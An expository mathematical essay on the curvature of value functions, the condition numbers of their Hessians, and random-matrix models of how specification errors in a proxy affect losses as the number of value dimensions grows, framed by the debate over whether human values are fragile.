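# Random-matrix models and the curvature of human value functions

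## Why the curvature of a value function matters

A value function U(x), which economists call a utility function, scores how good an outcome x is. The outcome is a list of n quantities that people care about, such as health, leisure or spending on some category of goods, and each quantity is a value dimension. A planner (a person, a ministry, an AI system) that wanted the best outcome would look for the x with the highest score. No planner has U itself, so planners use a proxy built from surveys, past choices, measurements or an attempt to write the values down, and they pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

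The harm from an error in the proxy depends on the shape of U around its best point. If U falls off evenly in every direction, the direction of the error matters little. If U falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, an error of a given size can be harmless or very harmful, depending on its direction. The open question is whether this unevenness grows as people value more things, which would make small specification errors more harmful.

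The curvature of a value function bears on whether human value is fragile, meaning that strong optimisation for almost-right values would produce an almost worthless world. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, disagree about this. The short research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* partly supports both sides. Flipping the sign of a value function is a tiny edit with the worst possible result, but if a convex loss function represents the values, a small change in its parameters moves the optimum only a little, by an amount that depends on the curvature.

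### Gradient, Hessian and condition number

The gradient of U is the list of its n slopes, one for each value dimension. At a best point x* in the interior of the possible outcomes, all the slopes are zero, so we need the second derivatives to describe how U changes nearby. The Hessian is the n-by-n table of these second derivatives. A diagonal entry is the rate at which the marginal value of one thing changes as the amount of it grows, and diminishing returns make it negative. An off-diagonal entry, or cross-partial, is the rate at which the marginal value of one thing changes as the amount of another grows.

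The curvature matrix A is minus the Hessian of U at the maximum x*. The minus sign makes all the eigenvalues of A positive if U curves downward in every direction there. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of U along its eigenvector, and the n eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. A direction with a large eigenvalue is stiff, meaning that a short step along it lowers U a lot. A direction with a small eigenvalue is soft, and one with eigenvalue zero is flat. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of A divided by the smallest.

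With two value dimensions, one can picture U as a hill on a map. Near the summit, the contour lines are ellipses, narrow in the stiff direction and long in the soft one. Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004) relate this shape to κ in the chapter *Unconstrained minimization* of their standard textbook, *Convex Optimization*. They show that the square of the ratio between the greatest and smallest widths of the region inside a contour approaches κ as the contour closes in on the optimum. Contours near the summit are therefore circular when κ = 1 and ten times as long as they are wide when κ = 100.

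The long axis need not line up with any single value dimension. For example, holidays by the sea and holidays in the mountains are close substitutes. If both diagonal entries of A are 0.505 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.495, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so κ is 100. The stiff direction is more of both kinds together, and the soft direction is trading one kind for the other. Anyone who varied one kind at a time would measure the same curvature twice and wrongly conclude that the hill was round, because all of the unevenness comes from the interaction between the two dimensions.

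U has a maximum, even though more health and more leisure are usually better, because time and money spent on one dimension are unavailable for the others. In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, Gabaix (2014) follows the usual approach in economics. He adds a Lagrange multiplier term to the utility function for each constraint, then maximises the sum as if it were unconstrained. In the formulas below, U already includes these terms.

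### What a specification error costs

Let δ be the step from the best point x* to the outcome that the planner actually picks. Because the slopes at x* are zero, the first term in the expansion of U that can differ from zero is the quadratic one:

U(x*) − U(x* + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀAδ

This is the loss from being in the wrong place. The next step is to find out how far a wrong proxy moves the choice. Call the proxy V, and let g, the gradient error, be the difference between the slopes of V and the slopes of U. Near x* the slopes of U are approximately −Aδ, so the slopes of V are approximately −Aδ + g. The planner stops where the slopes of V are zero, which gives

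δ ≈ A⁻¹g

Putting this δ into the loss, one factor of A cancels against one inverse, and what remains is

loss ≈ ½ gᵀA⁻¹g

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a gradient error of length r therefore shifts the choice by r/λ and loses r²/(2λ).

Suppose A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the gradient error has length 0.1. If the error lies in the stiff direction, the choice moves by 0.1 and the loss is 0.005. If it lies in the soft direction, the choice moves by 10 and the loss is 0.5, which is κ = 100 times as large. In the soft direction, the slope of U changes so slowly that the planner moves a long way before it offsets the error, and the small declines in U accumulate over that distance.

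Errors of placement have the opposite effect. A planner may know the values perfectly and still miss the target, for instance because a budget is rounded or an instrument is inaccurate. The size of δ is then fixed, so the first formula applies, and errors in stiff directions lose the most value.

| Error of length 0.1 | Stiff direction (curvature 1) | Soft direction (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
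| Gradient error: shift of the choice | 0.1 | 10 |
| Gradient error: loss | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Placement error: loss | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Loose discussions of sensitivity often confuse placement errors with gradient errors. If people barely care about a direction, that is a good reason to worry less about placement errors, but a reason to worry more about gradient errors.

This mathematics is not specific to human values. In numerical optimisation, *Unconstrained minimization* presents ½gᵀA⁻¹g, which is half the square of the Newton decrement, as an estimate of how far a point falls short of the optimum. The same amplification occurs in computation. When κ is large, a small error in the gradient can become a large error in the step, as the lecture notes *Problems with the Hessian Matrix* point out. In economics, Gabaix uses the quadratic loss to model which facts a person ignores, namely those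 whose neglect causes a loss smaller than the effort of attending to them. He also recalls a point that goes back to Akerlof and Yellen in 1985, that losses from small mistakes near an optimum are second-order. Halving g therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, whatever κ is.

Operations researchers meet the problem when a firm fits a statistical model of, say, demand and then chooses the best decision under that model. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) measure the damage as regret, the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest achievable cost. They find that when the model is wrong enough, large regrets are rarer if the firm fits it to make good decisions rather than for statistical accuracy alone. When the model is nearly correct, the ranking can reverse. In a related analysis, *The Bias-Variance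 Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) identify directions of model error that bias the decision by a negligible amount compared with the noise in the data. The parallel with stiff directions is only partial, since one sufficient condition they give for harmlessness is that the error points along the model's own parameters. Still, in both settings the harm an error does depends heavily on its direction as well as its size.

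### How far the formula reaches

The derivation assumes that U is close to quadratic over the whole distance the choice moves. In the example, the choice moves 0.1 units in the stiff direction and 10 in the soft one, so the assumption is least likely to hold in the soft direction, where the predicted loss is largest. A weaker assumption still gives bounds on the loss. If the curvature of U stays between m and M throughout the region, and g is the gradient error at the point the planner picks, then the loss is between |g|²/(2M) and |g|²/(2m), by a standard result in *Unconstrained minimization*. With m = 0.01 and M = 1, these bounds are again 0.005 and 0.5.

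The derivation also treats g as constant near the optimum, which assumes that the proxy has the right curvature. This is a strong assumption in soft directions. If the proxy understates the curvature by 0.005 in both directions of the example, the effect in the stiff direction is negligible. In the soft direction, however, the proxy has half the true curvature, so the choice moves by 20 instead of 10 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 2. If the proxy understated the curvature by 0.01, it would have no peak in the soft direction.

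The kind of mistake in the proxy also matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes proxies that omit some features from proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly. In one of his examples, true utility is the sum of two nonnegative features, x and y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner that counts only x leaves y at zero and gets a total of about 4.25, more than a third below the best.

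The same example can test the local formula. Suppose the proxy keeps both features but weights x at 1.1 and y at 0.9. Once U includes a price on resources, the curvature at the optimum is about 0.69 for each feature, and ½gᵀA⁻¹g predicts a loss of 0.0144. Solving the problem exactly gives 0.0145, about 0.2 per cent of the total. So the formula works well for modest weighting errors but is not useful when the proxy omits a feature altogether. Many of the frightening stories about misspecified values involve omissions, and curvature at the optimum does not determine the loss in those cases.

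### The average over errors

κ compares the worst direction with the best. A planner that does not know where its errors point may care more about the average. If the gradient error has length r and is equally likely to point anywhere, the expected loss is

½ r² × tr(A⁻¹)/n

where tr(A⁻¹), the trace of the inverse, is the sum of the reciprocals of all the eigenvalues. The quantity tr(A⁻¹)/n is the average multiplier. The same number governs the case of independent errors of equal typical size in each dimension. For the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01 it is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, and an error of length 0.1 costs 0.2525 on average, halfway between the two losses worked out above.

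When n is large, κ can be much larger than the average multiplier. If ninety-nine of a hundred value dimensions have curvature 1 and the other has curvature 0.01, κ is 100 but the average multiplier is only 1.99. If fifty of the hundred have curvature 0.01 instead, κ is still 100, but the average multiplier is 50.5. The claim that κ grows with the number of values is therefore weaker than the claim that typical losses do.

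Both numbers also depend on the units used to measure each dimension. In *Conditioning and Hessians in analytical and numerical optimization*, Smith therefore asks that data have an "appropriate" scale before anyone draws strong conclusions from a condition number.

### Why random matrices, and what else might be true

Computing κ for a real person would require the whole matrix A. With a hundred value dimensions, A contains 5,050 distinct second derivatives, of which 4,950 are cross-partials, such as how an extra hour of sleep changes the worth of a concert. No one seems to have published an estimate of this full spectrum of curvatures for any person.

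When a matrix is large and its entries are unknown, one can treat the entries as random draws and ask what eigenvalues such a matrix typically has. This baseline is called a random-matrix null. The two kinds of holiday show why it is appealing for values, since a single strong interaction was enough to turn an apparently round hill into one with κ = 100. With thousands of interactions, many more combinations of dimensions might have effects that nearly cancel, leaving a very soft direction, or reinforce one another, producing a very stiff one. This intuition suggests that κ increases with n because the largest and smallest curvatures move further apart.

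The model treats the entries of A as random because nobody has measured them, but human preferences may have structure that a random draw lacks. There are three structured alternatives to this null model. Under separable concave utility, U is a sum of functions of one dimension each, so every cross-partial is zero and κ depends only on how much the separate curvatures differ. If values have few effective dimensions, nearly all the curvature is in a few directions and U is almost flat in the rest, even if people name many things they care about. If preferences are hierarchical or modular, the dimensions fall into groups, such as kinds of food or uses of an evening. Dimensions interact strongly within a group and weakly across groups, so adding a new group need not change the curvature of the existing ones much.

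## What must be fixed before a value function has a condition number

To compare the random-matrix null with its structured rivals, we need a condition number κ for each, but preferences alone do not determine one. The same person's κ can be 1, 100 or infinite, depending on the units of measurement, which of many equivalent value functions represents the preferences, and how finely we divide the value dimensions.

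### Units

Suppose U has curvature 1 in a health index and curvature 1 in hours of leisure, with no interaction between them. Then κ is 1. If we count leisure in minutes, its curvature per squared minute is 1/3,600 and κ is 3,600, although the person's values are the same. In general, if x = Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix of conversion factors, the curvature matrix A becomes DAD in the new units. For a test problem with a hundred variables, *Unconstrained minimization* spreads the conversion factors from 1 to nearly γ and finds that κ rises roughly as γ² when γ is large.

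If we are allowed to mix dimensions as well as rescale them, we can always remove the unevenness by setting x = A^(−1/2)z. This turns the curvature matrix into the identity, so every strictly concave U has κ = 1 in some linear coordinates.

Rescaling alone cannot always bring κ to 1. The seaside and mountain holidays, with a κ of 100, already have equal curvature, and any other choice of relative units makes κ larger. We would need new coordinates, such as the total number of holidays and the difference between the two kinds.

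One might therefore define κ as the smallest value that any choice of units can produce. This number would be 1 for every diagonal A and 100 for the holidays, so it would measure only interactions. According to *Scalable Approximate Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning* (2023), convex optimisation can find the best scaling, but none of the common rules of thumb is guaranteed to reduce κ. *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) gives examples in which rescaling every dimension to have curvature 1 raises κ. The larger problem is that this definition picks the units that minimise κ for A, while the loss from a bad proxy depends on the errors the planner actually makes, which need not be of equal size in those units.

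### The error metric

An error metric determines which errors count as equally large. We can write it as a positive-definite matrix G, so that the squared size of a step δ is δᵀGδ. The condition number of the pair (A, G) is the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹A divided by the smallest. Equivalently, it is the largest loss from a step of size one divided by the smallest. If we measure the squared size of a gradient error g by gᵀG⁻¹g, the condition number is also the largest loss from a gradient error of a given size divided by the smallest.

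Anyone who computes κ directly from A has set G to the identity, usually without saying so. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace a similar confusion in machine learning to this habit. Researchers had used the Hessian H of a neural network's loss to measure how flat a minimum is, but the eigenvalues of H change with the parametrisation. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not, provided that G changes along with the coordinates. This also holds for nonlinear changes of coordinates, such as taking logarithms, because the extra term in the Hessian is multiplied by the gradient, which is zero at an optimum. The result holds for any G, so it does not help in choosing one.

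### Ordinal utility and the budget plane

Economists usually treat utility as ordinal, meaning that only the ranking of outcomes matters. If φ is any increasing function, φ(U) ranks outcomes exactly as U does and leads to the same choices. It does not have the same Hessian. Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, write out the change:

Hessian of φ(U) = φ′ × (Hessian of U) + φ″ ∇U∇Uᵀ

where ∇U is the gradient. The first term multiplies all the curvatures by the same positive number, which leaves κ alone. The second adds or removes curvature in the direction of the gradient. At an optimum with no binding constraint the gradient is zero and the second term disappears. At an optimum on a budget it does not, because the person would still like to have more.

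For example, let U = xy, where both goods have a price of 1 and the budget is 2. The best choice is x = y = 1. The square root and the logarithm of U represent the same preferences, but their curvature matrices at that point are very different.

| Value function | Eigenvalues of minus the Hessian | κ | Curvature along the budget line ÷ length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 and −1 | undefined | 0.71 |
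| √(xy) | 0.5 and 0 | infinite | 0.71 |
| log x + log y | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The last column is constant because of the budget. At the optimum the gradient is proportional to the prices, ∇U = λp, where λ is the value of an extra unit of money. A feasible trade-off z leaves total spending unchanged, so p·z = 0 and ∇U·z = 0. The term φ″(∇U·z)² therefore vanishes in every feasible direction, and φ multiplies the curvature in all of them by the same φ′. For a given error metric, every value function that represents the preferences thus has the same κ on the budget plane. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, also divides by the length of the gradient, which removes φ′ and makes the curvatures themselves independent of the representation. Dividing by λ instead expresses the loss in money.

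A unique maximum on the budget plane requires downward curvature only within the plane. *A Note on a Class of Utility and Production Functions* (Barten, Kloek and Lempers, 1968) shows this using the Hessian of xy, a function that curves upward in one direction and downward in another.

We might be able to keep the unrestricted κ if we agreed on one standard value function, and Rockafellar offers a candidate. He proves that, for smooth preferences with reliably curved indifference surfaces, any closed and bounded convex region of positive quantities has a minimally concave value function, and every other concave value function for those preferences is a concave transformation of it. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and he concludes that economists can essentially rely on cardinal utility.

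This standard is unhelpful for κ, though. *Characterizing Law of Demand Violations for Separable Utility* (Kannai and Selden, 2010) uses the same construction under the name "least concave". The Hessian of a least concave function has zero determinant at certain points, where the unrestricted κ is infinite. For some common preferences this happens everywhere, including when a person always spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The function √(xy) in the table is an example.

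If a value function also ranks gambles by their expected score, only changes to its zero or unit preserve that ranking, so its full Hessian is meaningful. But a planner who must spend exactly the budget can still move only within the budget plane. A proxy that overstates all marginal values by the same percentage has a gradient error in the direction of the prices, but still leads to the right choice.

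### Curved constraints

Many limits on what people can have are not linear. The second hour of training in a day may improve fitness less than the first, and a hospital may find each further reduction in waiting times harder than the last. Suppose the limit is h(x) = c. The Lagrange term then contributes curvature of its own, and the matrix to use is

A = −(Hessian of U) + λ × (Hessian of h)

restricted to the directions z that keep h constant to first order, so that ∇h·z = 0. Replacing U by φ(U) multiplies λ by φ′ as well, so κ on this tangent plane is still the same for every representation. After division by the length of ∇U, the two terms are the curvature of the indifference surface and the curvature of the feasible frontier, and what matters is their sum.

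In Neth's two-feature example, all the curvature comes from the second term, because U is a plain sum and only the resource limit is curved. A frontier that curves the other way, as with increasing returns to specialisation, subtracts curvature and can make a direction soft even if the person has firm tastes about it.

### Logarithmic utility worked through

Let U = Σaᵢ log xᵢ, where the weights aᵢ are positive and sum to 1, and let all prices and the budget equal 1. At the optimum, the marginal value aᵢ/xᵢ must be the same for every category, so xᵢ = aᵢ, and the person spends a share aᵢ of the budget on category i. The second derivative of aᵢ log xᵢ is −aᵢ/xᵢ², which equals −1/aᵢ at the optimum, so A = diag(1/aᵢ). Small categories have high curvature because a given sum of money changes them by a large percentage.

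With a hundred categories and aᵢ proportional to 1/i, the largest category has 19.3 per cent of the budget and the smallest has 0.193 per cent, so κ = 100. If we instead measure each category in units proportional to the square root of its budget share, xᵢ = √aᵢ zᵢ, the curvature becomes √aᵢ × (1/aᵢ) × √aᵢ = 1 in every category, so A is the identity and κ = 1.

These figures are for A before projection onto the budget plane. Within the plane, a change in one category must be offset by changes in others, so the largest curvature falls slightly and the smallest rises slightly. In money units, κ falls from 100 to about 85. Where A is the identity, κ stays at 1 because the identity projects to the identity on any plane. The table adds a third metric, in which equal percentage changes count as equal.

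| Errors that count as equally large | Curvature of category i | κ before projection | κ on the budget plane | Stiffest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sum of money | 1/aᵢ | 100 | about 85 | the smallest |
| The same multiple of √aᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| The same percentage of spending | aᵢ | 100 | about 64 | the largest |

The first and third metrics give the same κ before projection but rank the categories in opposite order. A planner should take the most care with minor categories if errors are equal in money terms, and with major categories if they are equal in percentage terms.

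The percentage row also shows that the split of curvature between tastes and constraints depends on the coordinates. With yᵢ = log xᵢ, the value function Σaᵢyᵢ is linear, but the budget constraint Σexp(yᵢ) = 1 is curved. All the curvature then comes from the constraint, and it equals aᵢ, as in the table.

The κ = 1 in the middle row is special to logarithmic utility, in which one per cent more of anything lowers its marginal value by about one per cent. Other value functions can give a larger κ in the same units.

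### Counting value dimensions

The number n also depends on how commodities are described. In the theory that Barten and Böhm survey, a commodity is defined by its physical characteristics, place and date, so bread today and the same bread tomorrow are two commodities. If quality varies continuously, or the future has no end, the list of commodities becomes infinite.

In the logarithmic example, if we split the smallest category into two equal parts and give each its own logarithmic term with half the weight, κ in money units rises from 100 to 200. If we instead split the largest category this way, or merge the fifty smallest into one category called "other", κ falls from 100 to 50. In square-root-of-share units, κ is 1 in every case.

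Even these splits assume that the balance between the two parts matters to the person, and often it does not. Someone may be indifferent between bread from the left of the shelf and bread from the right, in which case the proper term is a log(x₁ + x₂). Trading one for the other is then a flat direction, so κ is infinite under every error metric. Listing the two separately makes κ infinite even though the person's values have not changed and a planner who confuses the two loses no value.

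Finer lists tend to raise κ for a general reason. Suppose a new list keeps every move possible under the old one, with the same size and loss of value. The stiffest and softest old directions remain, and new directions can only widen the range, so κ cannot fall. Some growth with n is therefore automatic. This rule does not apply to the money metric, because splitting a category changes the sizes of moves. Moving one euro into a category has length 1, but after the category is split in two, moving fifty cents into each half has length 0.71.

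Repackaging goods can also change the interactions between them. Kannai and Selden point out that preferences that do not look separable in the original goods can be separable in linear combinations of them, such as bundles or the attributes that goods provide. The cross-partials then disappear when the value function is written in terms of those combinations.

A claim about how κ grows with n therefore needs a rule for adding dimensions. For logarithmic utility in money units, κ before projection is the largest weight divided by the smallest. If the weights fall as 1/i, κ equals n. If each weight is 10 per cent smaller than the one before, κ grows exponentially and is about 34,000 at n = 100. If all the weights are equal, κ stays at 1. These rules differ only in how much weight they give each new dimension. Drawing the entries of A at random does not determine that weight unless the model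 also fixes the scale of each new dimension.

### Choosing a metric

Money is the simplest metric when the errors are sums of money, as when a ministry rounds its allocations to the nearest million. It removes the arbitrary choice between hours and minutes and puts all purchases on one scale. But κ in money units depends on how spending is classified, as the splits above showed. Another problem is that health and friendship have no market price. Their marginal values could serve as implicit prices, but the planner would have to estimate these from U, so mistakes about U would also affect the metric.

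A mathematical argument for budget share treats shares like probabilities, since both are positive and sum to 1. Caticha's *The Basics of Information Geometry* (2014) explains a theorem of Čencov (also spelled Chentsov) about distances between probability distributions. Suppose a loaded die has one probability for each of 1, 2 and 3, and another for each of 4, 5 and 6. Reporting only "low" or "high" gives the same information as tossing a biased coin. If the distance between two such dice must equal the distance between the matching coins, and the same must hold for every subdivision of outcomes in fixed proportions, then only one metric is possible, up to overall scale. In that metric, a small change dθ in the probabilities θ has squared length Σdθᵢ²/θᵢ.

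Using units of √aᵢ gives this metric, with budget shares in place of probabilities. A change in total food spending has the same size in it after food is split into bread and fruit in fixed proportions. The economist Henri Theil also used budget shares to scale demand. In the logarithmic example, the exact loss from choosing x is Σaᵢ log(aᵢ/xᵢ), which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small errors, this loss is half the squared distance in the metric. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states the same relation for probability distributions in general.

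In the hundred-category example, an error of size 0.01 in this metric is 2.3 per cent of spending in the largest category and 23 per cent in the smallest. The theorem does not prove that planners' errors follow this pattern. Planners plausibly know less about minor categories, but one with good records of small purchases might not.

A third option is to count the smallest change that a person would notice as one unit in every dimension. This works even for things without a price. It resembles one of Caticha's derivations, in which two distributions are close when they are hard to tell apart, though he means by statistical evidence rather than by feeling. For many sensations, the smallest noticeable change is roughly a fixed percentage of the existing level (Weber's law). If this held for spending, the percentage row of the table would apply. However, people can fail to notice things that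 matter to them, such as a slow loss of hearing. And if "noticing" just means feeling worse off by some fixed amount, every unit step is equally bad by definition, so κ is 1 for everyone, whatever their values.

For predicting losses, the best metric comes from the covariance of the errors that the specifier, whoever writes the proxy, actually makes. If the gradient errors average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, we set G = Σ, and the expected loss is half the trace of A⁻¹Σ. For placement errors, G is the inverse of their covariance matrix. This choice accounts for correlated mistakes, such as undervaluing everything that is hard to measure. It also sometimes supports using budget share. If a planner estimates the shares by sampling units of spending at random, the variance of each error is nearly proportional to the share when the share is small, and the resulting metric on the budget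 plane is exactly Čencov's.

But a planner rarely knows this covariance, and different error models imply different losses. The resulting κ depends on both the planner and the person. A planner who infers values from shopping records and one who uses interviews can face different condition numbers for the same preferences.

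## What random-matrix models predict

Different rules for drawing A at random give opposite answers about κ. Cuesta-Albertos and Wschebor (2002) point out in *Condition Numbers and Extrema of Random Fields* that, for random matrices in general, the behaviour of the condition number depends on what "choosing A at random" means. For a value function U, one can draw every second derivative at random, add random interactions to ordinary diminishing returns, or build U from random considerations that each bear on many dimensions.

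The figures below take the error metric as settled.

### Every second derivative at random

Let A be symmetric, and let its off-diagonal entries be independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation s. In the standard version the diagonal entries are independent normal draws too, with variance 2s². Mathematicians call this the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. When n is large, the eigenvalues fill the interval from −2s√n to 2s√n, and their density at λ is

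√(4s²n − λ²) / (2πs²n)

This is the semicircle law, which the physicist Eugene Wigner found. With s = 1 and n = 100, the curvatures run from −20 to 20.

The density is symmetric around zero, so about half the eigenvalues are negative, and U curves upward in about half of the eigenvector directions. This makes x* a saddle point rather than a local maximum. The share of negative eigenvalues hardly varies between draws. *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?* (2010) gives a formula in which the variance of the number of eigenvalues in an interval grows only as the logarithm of the number expected there. With a hundred dimensions, the number of negative eigenvalues will rarely differ from fifty by more than a few.

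Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, calculate the chance that all the eigenvalues are positive. For large n it is of order

exp(−(ln 3/4) n²) ≈ exp(−0.2747 n²)

whatever the value of s. If the signs of the eigenvalues were independent, the chance would be 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand at n = 10. It is much smaller because eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another. Dean and Majumdar treat them as electric charges on a line, held together by a bowl-shaped potential. Pushing all the charges to one side costs energy for every pair of them, and the number of pairs grows as n².

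We can check the formula against exact values for small matrices. The chance that all eigenvalues are positive is 1/2 for n = 1, (2 − √2)/4 or 0.146 for n = 2, and (π − 2√2)/(4π) or 0.025 for n = 3. Minus the natural logarithm of the chance increases by 1.228 and then by 1.771. These increases differ by 0.543, close to the 0.549 that a term of 0.2747n² would give. *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* also reports a coefficient of 0.2755 fitted to simulations. The exponent has a sizeable term proportional to n as well, so the leading term alone overstates the chance. At n = 10 the leading term gives about 10⁻¹², while a quadratic that also matches the exact values gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At n = 100 the chance is around 10⁻¹²⁰⁰.

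One could object that A is by definition the curvature at a maximum, so we should look only at the draws whose eigenvalues all happen to be positive. Dean and Majumdar work out this case too. The spectrum is then no longer a semicircle. Its density diverges as 1/√λ near zero, so the smallest eigenvalues cluster just above zero. This makes the largest of n eigenvalues of order n² times the smallest, so κ grows as n², and for large n the maximum is nearly flat in some directions.

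Drawing the whole function U at random may be more natural than drawing its Hessian. Dean and Majumdar note that for smooth Gaussian random functions, the chance that a randomly chosen stationary point is a minimum (or, by symmetry, a maximum) falls only as exp(−ψn), where ψ depends on how the function's values at different points are correlated. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) surveys such functions, which serve as simple models in the physics of glasses, neuroscience, machine learning, economics and ecology. In the simplest ones, the Hessian at a stationary point is a random matrix plus a multiple of the identity that depends on the point's height. At the highest peaks, this multiple of the identity gives the same downward curvature in every direction, and the random matrix adds variation around it.

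### Diminishing returns plus random interactions

A purely random matrix leaves out diminishing returns, the best-established fact about preferences. To include them, choose units in which every dimension has curvature 1 on its own, and let only the cross-partials be random:

A = I + sW

where W is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal and independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation 1 elsewhere. If s = 0.05, a typical interaction is one-twentieth as strong as a dimension's own diminishing returns.

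Adding the identity moves every eigenvalue up by 1. The semicircle now runs from 1 − 2s√n to 1 + 2s√n, so

κ ≈ (1 + 2s√n) / (1 − 2s√n)

as long as the denominator is positive. With s = 0.05, κ is 3 at n = 25 and 19 at n = 81, and near n = 100 the lower edge reaches zero and U stops being concave. *The Instability of Markets* uses the same calculation to argue that markets become unstable as the number of interacting prices grows, and Robert May had earlier applied it to ecosystems.

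In a matrix of finite size, the largest and smallest eigenvalues lie inside these edges by about 1.21 × s × n^(−1/6) on average. The factor 1.21 comes from the Tracy–Widom distribution, a limiting law for the largest eigenvalue. This correction lowers κ at n = 81 from 19 to about 14 and raises the n at which concavity is usually lost from 100 to about 106. Beyond that point the chance of a maximum soon becomes negligible. Dean and Majumdar's formula, which also lets the diagonal vary a little, gives a chance below one in 10¹³ at n = 144.

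If interactions instead weaken as the number of values grows, with s = c/√n, the edges are 1 − 2c and 1 + 2c, and κ stays at (1 + 2c)/(1 − 2c) for every large n. With c = 0.25, κ is 3 whether a person values a hundred things or a million.

The squared interactions of one dimension with all the others sum to about ns². If s is fixed, this sum grows in proportion to n, and concavity fails when the sum reaches a quarter. If s = c/√n, the sum stays at c². The prediction for large n therefore depends on whether a new value dimension adds to the total interaction of each existing one or takes a share of a fixed total.

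One reason to keep s fixed is that the interaction between a person's sleep and exercise does not weaken when concerts are added to the list. But this applies only to interactions already on the list, and new dimensions may interact more weakly than the old ones. A person with a thousand value dimensions can have a strict best point only if independent interactions between all pairs have a standard deviation below about 0.016. Interactions of 0.05 are possible only if they are rare or follow some pattern. So a person with a long list of values and a strict best point cannot be a typical draw from the fixed-strength model.

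The predictions also depend on the assumption that interactions average zero. If every off-diagonal entry of A is 0.05, so that all pairs of dimensions are mild substitutes, A has n − 1 eigenvalues of 0.95 and one of 0.95 + 0.05n. The large eigenvalue corresponds to increasing every dimension equally. κ is then 6.3 at n = 100 and about 54 at n = 1,000. If every off-diagonal entry is −0.05, so that all pairs are mild complements, that same direction loses its downward curvature at n = 21. A budget plane with equal prices excludes this direction, because nobody can have more of everything on a fixed budget. The remaining eigenvalues are all equal, so κ is 1 in both cases.

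### Random considerations

The semicircle models draw interactions directly. Another possibility is that interactions arise because people care about things that depend on many dimensions at once. Keeping the week manageable, for example, depends on working hours, commuting, childcare and sleep. Suppose that there are m such considerations, and that consideration k puts a weight on every dimension, collected in a vector g_k. Each consideration lowers U by the square of the deviation from its target, so a step δ from the optimum costs

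(1/2m) Σ (g_k·δ)²

If the vectors g_k are the columns of an n-by-m matrix G, the curvature matrix is

A = GGᵀ/m

When the entries of G are independent standard normal draws, GGᵀ is a Wishart matrix. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so U never curves upward. If m is smaller than n, however, some steps leave every consideration on target, so U is flat in n − m directions and κ is infinite.

When n and m are both large and n/m is close to a number y below 1, the eigenvalues of A fill the interval from (1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)², with density

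√((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πyλ)

where a and b are the two ends of the interval. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. It implies that

κ ≈ ((1 + √y) / (1 − √y))²

*Average-case complexity without the black swans* (Amelunxen and Lotz, 2015) states the equivalent result for κ(G), the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of G. The condition number of A is κ(G) squared, so figures for κ(G) from the mathematical literature must be squared before they apply to curvature.

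With two considerations per dimension, y is 1/2 and κ is about 34, however many dimensions there are. With ten per dimension, κ is about 3.7. As m falls towards n, the lower edge of the interval approaches zero and κ grows without bound.

### As many considerations as dimensions

The case m = n most strongly supports the idea that curvature becomes very uneven. Cuesta-Albertos and Wschebor quote Alan Edelman's 1988 theorem that, for a square matrix G, the average of log κ(G) is log n + 1.537 plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Doubling this and taking the exponential gives a typical κ(A) of about 21.6n², which is about 2,200 at n = 10 and 216,000 at n = 100.

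These figures are geometric means. Edelman and Sutton, in *Tails of Condition Number Distributions*, give the limiting distribution:

P(κ(G)/n > x) → 1 − exp(−2/x − 2/x²)

The median of κ(A) is therefore about 13.5n², somewhat below the geometric mean. At n = 100, about 96 per cent of draws have a κ between 10,000 and 100 million. The ordinary mean of κ(G) is infinite because a few draws are almost exactly flat in some direction. Amelunxen and Lotz call such draws "black swans" and argue they make the mean a poor guide to what people meet in practice. For the kind of condition number they study, excluding a set of draws with probability below e⁻ⁿ reduces the mean to a polynomial in n. However, the typical κ in the square model still grows as n².

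A few additional considerations remove most of this danger. Suppose that a person has five value dimensions. With five considerations, Edelman and Sutton's estimate gives a chance of about 8 per cent that κ(A) exceeds 10,000. With ten considerations, the chance is below 6 × 10⁻⁷, according to Chen and Dongarra (2008), in *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices*. They also prove a bound that holds for matrices of any size, not only in the limit. For m ≥ n, it keeps the geometric mean of κ(A) below

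91.5 × (m / (m − n + 1))²

The constant is loose, but the formula shows that κ depends on the size of m relative to the surplus of considerations over dimensions. If the surplus is a fixed share of m, κ stays bounded. If the surplus grows as √n, the Marchenko–Pastur edges give a κ of about 16n. If the surplus stays fixed, κ grows as n².

Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava (2026), in *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values*, prove a similar result for averages. Every moment of κ(G) stays bounded as the matrix grows if the ratio of its two dimensions tends to any number except 1, and diverges if the ratio tends to 1. When there are fewer considerations than dimensions, their κ excludes the flat directions, which still matter to a planner who might make errors in them.

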